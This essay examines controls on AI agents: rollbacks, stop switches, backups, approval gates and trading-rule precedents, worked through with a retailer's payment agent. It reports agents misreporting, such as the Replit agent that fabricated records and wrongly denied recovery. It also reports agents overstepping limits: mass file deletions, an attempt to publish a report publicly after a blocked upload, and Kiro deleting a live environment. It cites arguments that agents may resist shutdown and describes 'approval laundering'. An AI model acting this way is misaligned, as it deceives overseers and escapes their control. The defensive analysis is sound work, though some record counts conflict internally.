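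Rollbacks could also stop harm from spreading between agents. If a hijacked agent sent others a message that could hijack them too, whoever runs the messaging channel could withdraw the message. Rollbacks might make new bargains possible as well. For example, two people could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules.

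The party that has to undo a transaction may resist. An online shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents cancel orders at unpredictable rates, and somebody has to assess each request. Governments could step in, as the United States did when it gave consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Customers could also abuse rollbacks, for example by changing their minds about a purchase and falsely blaming their agents. The paper leaves this problem for further research.

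The other concern is moral hazard. If a bank reversed every mistaken payment at no charge, the retailer would have little reason to phone suppliers to check new bank details, and the bank would pay for the retailer's carelessness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that users pay a premium or part of each loss, as they do with insurance. This seems workable for payments, because the loss has a price. It doesn't help with physical injury, the paper's example of harm that nobody can undo.

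Working systems are narrower than these proposals. The paper cites a runtime (software that carries out a language model's actions) that Patil and colleagues built in 2024, which can return to a saved state. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to check the code beforehand, so it makes sense to let the action happen and keep a way to undo it. Restoring a saved state can undo an edit to a file, but it can't recover money the agent has sent.

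Commercial products work the same way. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a "rewind" function from the security company Rubrik, which takes snapshots of files, databases and code so that customers can reverse an agent's changes. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and anything else outside the customer's control are harder to undo. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends having an ordinary script carry out critical tasks, because the script can first write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. The retailer's undo file would record that supplier 417's account ended in 0352.

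### Why some deleted data came back

Deleted data is the easiest kind of damage to undo if a copy exists, so news reports of agents deleting data are a useful comparison. The quality of the evidence for these reports varies.

In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent also fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent said no. But Replit had saved checkpoints, and the data was restored from them. A company spokesman told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer and that Replit had since made it search the company's documentation before answering such questions. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have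 given up on data that still existed. After an incident, the deployer should ask the provider's staff whether the data can be recovered.

The second case in the table dates from September 2026 and rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked the agent Claude Code to repair software without touching his working files. One job involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, in which 614 folders were links to the live files. The agent wrote a cleanup script that followed these links and deleted live files. The script removed 55,550 files, of which the developer had expected to lose 7,332. It also destroyed the history that Git, a program that tracks versions of files, could have used to restore them. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* quotes the developer admitting that he had not been properly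 using GitHub, a service that would have kept a copy elsewhere.

The Swedish television case is disputed. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

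The last case comes from Landymore, in *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, and rests on one user's account.

| Case | What was lost | How fast | Recovered? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | 1,206 records of executives | In seconds, by the agent's own account | Yes | Replit had saved checkpoints |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 working files | 103 seconds | No | The version history was among the files deleted |
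| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026; AI's role disputed | The edit of a whole season | Not reported | No, but the raw footage survived | The backup system failed |
| Google Antigravity, December 2025 | The contents of a hard drive | Not reported | No | Not reported |

The speed of the deletions had little to do with the outcome. All the deletions whose speed is known were too fast for anyone to step in, but Lemkin still got his data back because of something Replit had done before the agent started. In the Claude Code case, the developer had a version history but kept it where the agent's script could delete it. PocketOS made the same mistake by keeping its backups on the volume its agent deleted.

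Before any accident, a deployer should confirm that no credential the agent can reach could be used to delete the backups, then restore a backup to a separate machine and time how long this takes. A company that has never tried to restore a backup doesn't know whether its backups work.

### Whether agents defeat stop switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these traditional tools suit AI agents. A kill switch, as they describe it, shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to anticipate and specify those events. They argue that this will often be impossible when an agent works by itself in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none.

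Their point about triggers applies to automatic switches, because a person with a stop button doesn't need a list of events that should trigger it. Yue recognised at once that her agent was doing something wrong, but she had no working button within reach. People are often too slow to stop an agent in time, though, so automatic switches matter more.

The 2010 pause shows that a trigger can work without anyone foreseeing the cause. CME did not need to predict that one firm would sell so many contracts that afternoon, because it had specified a symptom that many causes would produce. Mass deletion has such a symptom too. If the developer's computer had stopped any script after 8,000 deletions, which is more than the job required, the script would have run for about 15 seconds at its average pace, and at least 40,218 of the 48,218 live files would have survived. The operating system or the file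 storage would have to enforce the limit, since the agent wrote the script itself.

Huang explains why deployers rarely have limits of this kind. Users say what they want in ordinary language, while the safeguards apply to individual operations, such as whether the agent may run a certain command. The harm comes from the combined effect of many operations, each plausible on its own. A limit on totals addresses part of this problem, but it would not have caught the retailer's fraud, which took one edit and one payment. The rule about recently changed accounts would have caught it, but Gardhouse and colleagues are right that no rule will exist for a harm nobody has seen before.

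They also cite research on whether an agent would let anyone stop it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that agents that meet a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Nothing public suggests that Yue's agent did this. But a stop mechanism that the agent cannot reach or alter guards against both this behavior and ordinary faults, and it takes little extra work.

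The objection about safe states is weak for the deployer's own data, because a 9.30 snapshot can serve as the safe state without anyone having to define one in the abstract. The objection is much stronger once the agent has affected the outside world. Restoring the retailer's records to 9.30 doesn't restore the bank's, and that mismatch would cause the duplicate payments. Halting can be unsafe too. A payment agent can stop for an afternoon without harm, but after a fortnight suppliers will be asking for their money. A robot carrying a heavy load may have no safe place to stop.

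Many programmers think the problem is simpler than this. The Reddit commenters who read about the 48,218 files blamed the developer for having no remote backup, and TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup. On this view, the agents exposed missing backups and excessive permissions, which engineers have known how to fix for decades. The Swedish case supports this view whether a person or an agent deleted the season, because a working backup would have saved it.

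They are largely right about deletion. But deletions may be over-represented in the news, because the victim notices a missing database immediately, whereas a leaked file or a misdirected payment can go unnoticed for weeks. Backups can't undo a leak or a misdirected payment. Agents also make old faults more damaging. A person clearing out folders by hand would probably have noticed the live files disappearing long before 48,218 of them were gone.

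Permissions are harder to fix than backups. Some agents have more permissions than they need. Yue's agent, for example, did not need permission to delete anything until she had approved a list. But the retailer's agent has to change supplier records and send payments to do its job. It used both permissions as intended when it paid the fraudster, and removing either would mean giving that part of the work back to a person.

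## Checks placed before actions that cannot be undone

The retailer can let its agent keep its permissions for supplier records and payments but require some actions to pass through an approval gate, where they wait until a person or a fixed rule permits them. A gate before every tool call would make the agent useless, so the retailer first has to work out which actions need one.

### Sorting the agent's actions

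The answer depends on how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo. The retailer could proceed like this:

1. List every action that the agent's credentials allow, including those its job never requires. PocketOS lost its database through a token that its founder had created for managing web domains.
2. Estimate the worst plausible loss from one wrong action, and from a full day of them.
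3. Establish who could undo the action, how long they would have, and whether they would need somebody else's consent.
4. Ask what the action makes possible later.
5. Assign a control, beginning with those that work without anyone's attention.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever somebody adds a tool or raises a limit.

Step 4 is easy to skip. The retailer can reverse a change of bank details in seconds, so a simple rating would let it through. But the change determines where every later payment goes, and the retailer can't reverse those payments, so the change needs at least as much control as a payment.

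| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, emails and records | Little by itself | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Correct a postal address | A lost letter | Yes | Allow, with a cap on changes per hour |
| Change bank details, a phone number or an email address | Every later payment to that supplier | The edit, but not the payments | A person telephones the supplier first, on the number in the contract |
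| Pay a matched invoice of up to €10,000 to an account unchanged for 30 days | Up to €10,000 | Only with the payee's help | Limits that the bank enforces |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Tens of thousands of euros | Only with the payee's help | One person approves |
| Pay an account added or changed in the past 30 days | The full amount, probably to a fraudster | Rarely | Two-day hold, then two people approve |
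| Email a supplier | A leak or a false promise | No | Fixed wording, to addresses on file |
| Delete a supplier record | Loss of the record | Yes, from a backup | Withhold; the agent may mark a record inactive |
| Export the supplier list | Every supplier's bank details | No | Withhold |

Phone numbers need the same control as bank details because the telephone check relies on them. A fraudster who first gets the agent to change the supplier's number will answer the retailer's call.

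*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for checking an agent's actions against a list of rules. The software first blocks anything forbidden, then lets through anything expressly allowed, and sends the rest to a person, including actions that nobody thought of. The check holds up harmless work if its categories are too coarse, but very fine categories require a long list of rules that somebody has to maintain.

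### How each control works and how it fails

Withholding a permission is the most reliable control because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. An agent with no credential for exporting the supplier list can't export it, even if a forged email tells it to. The control fails if the agent can get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are built to look for another path after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case among the company's own staff in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it.

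Limits on spending and on the rate of actions don't prevent a loss, but they cap it. They have to cover totals as well as single actions. If the bank refuses only payments above €10,000, the agent's usual 96 payments could still come to

96 × €10,000 = €960,000 a day,

against €288,000 on a normal day if invoices average €3,000. A daily cap of €350,000 would close most of that gap. The bank should enforce both limits, since a limit in the agent's standing instructions is only text that the model may disregard. Limits miss anything that stays beneath them, as the fraud did, and they tend to creep upwards, because staff mostly notice a limit when it blocks something legitimate.

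A delay gives the retailer time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. The retailer could hold any payment to a changed account for two working days and notify the supplier at its old email address, so that the real supplier learns of the change before the money leaves. Without the notice, the delay would not help, because the retailer took weeks to find the fraud. Delays also annoy people with real emergencies, who will press for a way to skip them, and a fraudster's email is quite likely to claim an emergency.

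Other parties run some of these checks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare a payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if they don't match, although companies can opt out for batches of payments. When an agent sends the payment, the warning goes to the agent, which may carry on anyway, so the software company has to make a mismatch block the payment.

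Staged execution means doing a small part first and checking the result. The retailer could send €1 to a new account and telephone the supplier to ask whether it arrived. An agent with 500 addresses to correct could change ten and wait for someone to check them. Software can also let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with checks only on what leaves it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent, but the sandbox has to be set up correctly. Staging is misleading when the first part isn't typical of the rest, as when Summer Yue's agent moved from a small test inbox to her real one. It also can't help with an action that can't be divided, such as sending one email.

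Human approval is the most flexible control and the hardest to do well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the request should include a plain summary of the action, a colour that indicates how reversible it is, and the agent's reasons. The reviewer should be able to modify the action as well as approve or reject it, and if nobody answers, the agent should pause. Approval for a payment should cover only that payment, with its exact amount and account number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which an agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

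A second approver helps only if the two people judge independently. If each independently catches 80 per cent of bad payments, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If the second approves whatever the first has approved, they still miss 20 per cent, even though the retailer pays for two reviews. It is better for one to check the invoice against the order and the other to check the account with the supplier.

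### The precedent in securities trading

Financial regulators faced fast, irreversible actions by software well before AI agents existed. Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), and later penalised Knight Capital under the rule.

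The market access rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to keep controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. Their software must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. It must also keep a written description of them in its records. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, firms test the controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them each year based on those tests.

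The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Most of its main controls have a counterpart for a payment agent.

| Article | What the trading firm must do | Counterpart for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Set limits on the number, price and value of orders before an algorithm goes live | Begin with a few suppliers and low payment limits |
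| 12 | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Be able to cancel every payment in the bank's queue |
| 15(1) | Block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and cap the number of messages | Have the bank refuse payments above a set amount or number |
| 15(3) | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until designated staff re-enable it | Halt the agent after three changes of bank details in a day until the manager restarts it |
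| 15(6) | Release a blocked order only as an exception, after the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it | Require two people in different departments to release a blocked payment |
| 28 | If the firm trades at high frequency, record each order immediately and keep the record for five years | Log each payment as the agent sends it and keep the entry for five years |

The stop function depends on records, because a firm can cancel the right orders only if it knows which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. Article 12 therefore requires firms to be able to identify the sender. The record of an order also has a field for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

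The software checks each order against these limits before it leaves the firm and blocks any order that breaks one, without anyone having to watch a screen. People set the limits beforehand, decide whether to switch a disabled system back on, and judge exceptions one at a time, all of which they can do at their own speed. The regulation also requires the trader and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. But at Knight Capital's average pace, about 7,400 transactions would go through in five seconds, so monitoring can only back up the limits.

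Most of these controls also suit supplier payments, which resemble securities orders, but they fit much of what general-purpose agents do less well. Limits work on numbers, such as an order's price and quantity, and no number in an email shows that it gives away a trade secret. Orders also leave a trading firm through a few known connections, where one set of controls can check them all, whereas an agent may have dozens of tools and try another when one is blocked. The kill function is also less useful for agents, because it cancels orders that the market hasn't yet executed, and many tool calls take effect immediately.

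Testing is also less informative for an agent than for a trading algorithm. An agent's behaviour can change because of an email it has just read. A trading algorithm may react to new prices, but its code stays the same until somebody changes it, and Article 5 requires firms to record who made and approved each change. Finally, trading firms are licensed, hold capital against losses and answer to a supervisor. Exchanges can also pause trading when a firm's own controls fail, whereas the retailer can rely only on its bank.

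### What happens when software asks for approval

Whatever the fixed rules can't settle reaches a person. If the finance manager approved every payment, at three minutes each, it would take her

96 × 3 = 288 minutes, or 4.8 hours a day.

Approving only the ten largest would take her 30 minutes, about a tenth of the time needed to approve them all. If those ten averaged €12,000, she would check €120,000 of the day's €288,000, or 42 per cent of the money.

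The fraudulent payment of €8,640 would be among the 86 that she doesn't see. A fraudster who learned roughly where the cutoff was could always stay below it. The agent might also do harm without making a payment. Nobody knows which ten payments are the largest until the day is over, so she would have to hold every payment until then or use a fixed threshold, which would make the number of approvals vary from day to day.

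Approving all 96 might not catch the fraud either, because of automation bias and approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2010 and 2012 which found that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit, and that few phone users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

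Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are the most detailed for AI agents. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect delivery pressure or a need to keep moving, and shouldn't count as evidence of trust.

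In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one ordinary prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

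The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue. The starting point of 17 per cent is more worrying, because it suggests that asking people less often would not be enough to make them attentive. Adding a person behind the classifier would also have done little, since testers had refused six of the 116 commands that it let through.

The study has limits. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing at stake, and the company was about to make the classifier its default. The commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous, unlike a forged change of bank details. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in the earlier post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

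Reports of real damage are consistent with the study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

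*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant permission prompts and an AI reviewer they may have little or no control over.

Few actions need a gate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and that 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. But for an agent as busy as the retailer's, 0.8 per cent would be about 154 calls a day, and approving them at three minutes each would take a person 7.7 hours. Counting single calls would also leave out the change of bank details, which is reversible until a payment follows it.

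The kind of request seems to matter as well as the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down for taste or design rather than safety, but the figure suggests that users read plans. For the retailer, the best request is one that nobody can approve with a click. Before a change of bank details takes effect, the software could require the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed it by telephone and the last four digits of the account number that person read out.

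### Approving the steps and missing the result

Suppose one clerk approves a change to a payee's bank details because the email requesting it looks genuine. Twenty minutes later, a colleague approves a payment because the amount, date and payee's name are all correct. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they send the money to a fraudster. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show what the approved steps do together.

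He illustrates the point with a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to fix a problem by deleting the environment it was working on and building it again. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. The agents reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody had to review their changes to live systems.

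Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It added that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a manual change, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. Afterwards it introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

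The two accounts disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent nevertheless did it. A badly configured role is more dangerous when given to an agent that may choose a drastic solution and carry it out without asking a colleague. Amazon's remedy, review by a second person, guards against mistakes by both agents and people.

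The case supports Huang only in part. An Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The public accounts don't establish whether the engineers had switched this off or had approved the steps without foreseeing the result. If nobody approved anything, the problem was a missing gate rather than a gate at the wrong level. The case does show how approving single steps could have failed, because deleting an environment and creating one are both routine tasks for a cloud engineer, and the harm lay in how long customers would go without the service in between.

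A gate can account for combinations if the request includes the relevant history. The second clerk would probably have stopped the payment if the request had stated that the account number was changed 20 minutes earlier because of an email. Another approach is to define the result beforehand. Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify its outcome. The retailer could define the outcome as "each invoice paid once, to an account the supplier has confirmed by telephone", which a program can check before the money leaves. Many tasks cannot be defined this way, and Huang thinks that giving an agent such a task amounts to granting it a licence.

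### Whether gates cancel the benefit of an agent

One objection to these checks is that people deploy agents so that they don't have to supervise the work. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive of the networking company Extreme Networks argues that reviewing every action prevents organisations from getting the full benefit of autonomy and doesn't create accountability, because approval becomes a ritual. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted automated approval, users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Both companies sell products in this market, and users who choose automated approval may have been more productive anyway.

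McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight can take 70 to 75 per cent of a banking agent's variable running costs, and tokens 20 to 25 per cent. McKinsey doesn't publish the data behind either estimate. Even at that share, oversight can cost little if the total is small. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, where it expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' work, the total cost per customer falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30.

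The retailer's figures are similar. Suppose a clerk needs 15 minutes to match an invoice, update the records and pay it. Doing all 96 by hand would take 24 hours of work a day, or three full-time clerks. Even if the manager approved every payment, the approvals would take 4.8 hours a day, saving 80 per cent of the labour. The controls in the table would take much less time. If two suppliers a week change their bank details and each telephone call takes ten minutes, those calls, the check most likely to have caught the fraud, would take an average of four minutes a day.

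The objection is stronger when checking an action takes almost as long as doing it. A reviewer can compare an account number with a contract in three minutes, but someone judging a legal opinion or a large change to a program may need to redo much of the work. The objection also holds when waiting does damage. A supplier can usually wait until morning for its money, but an agent that repairs computer networks at 2 a.m. is of little use if it has to wait for an engineer to wake up. In such cases, operators have to rely mainly on limits set in advance, such as allowing the agent to restart equipment but not to erase its settings.

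Some tasks involve actions that are urgent, irreversible and as hard to check as to perform. No arrangement of checks gives a deployer both speed and safety on these tasks. If the checks that the risk calls for cancel out everything saved by using an agent, the deployer is better off leaving the task with people.
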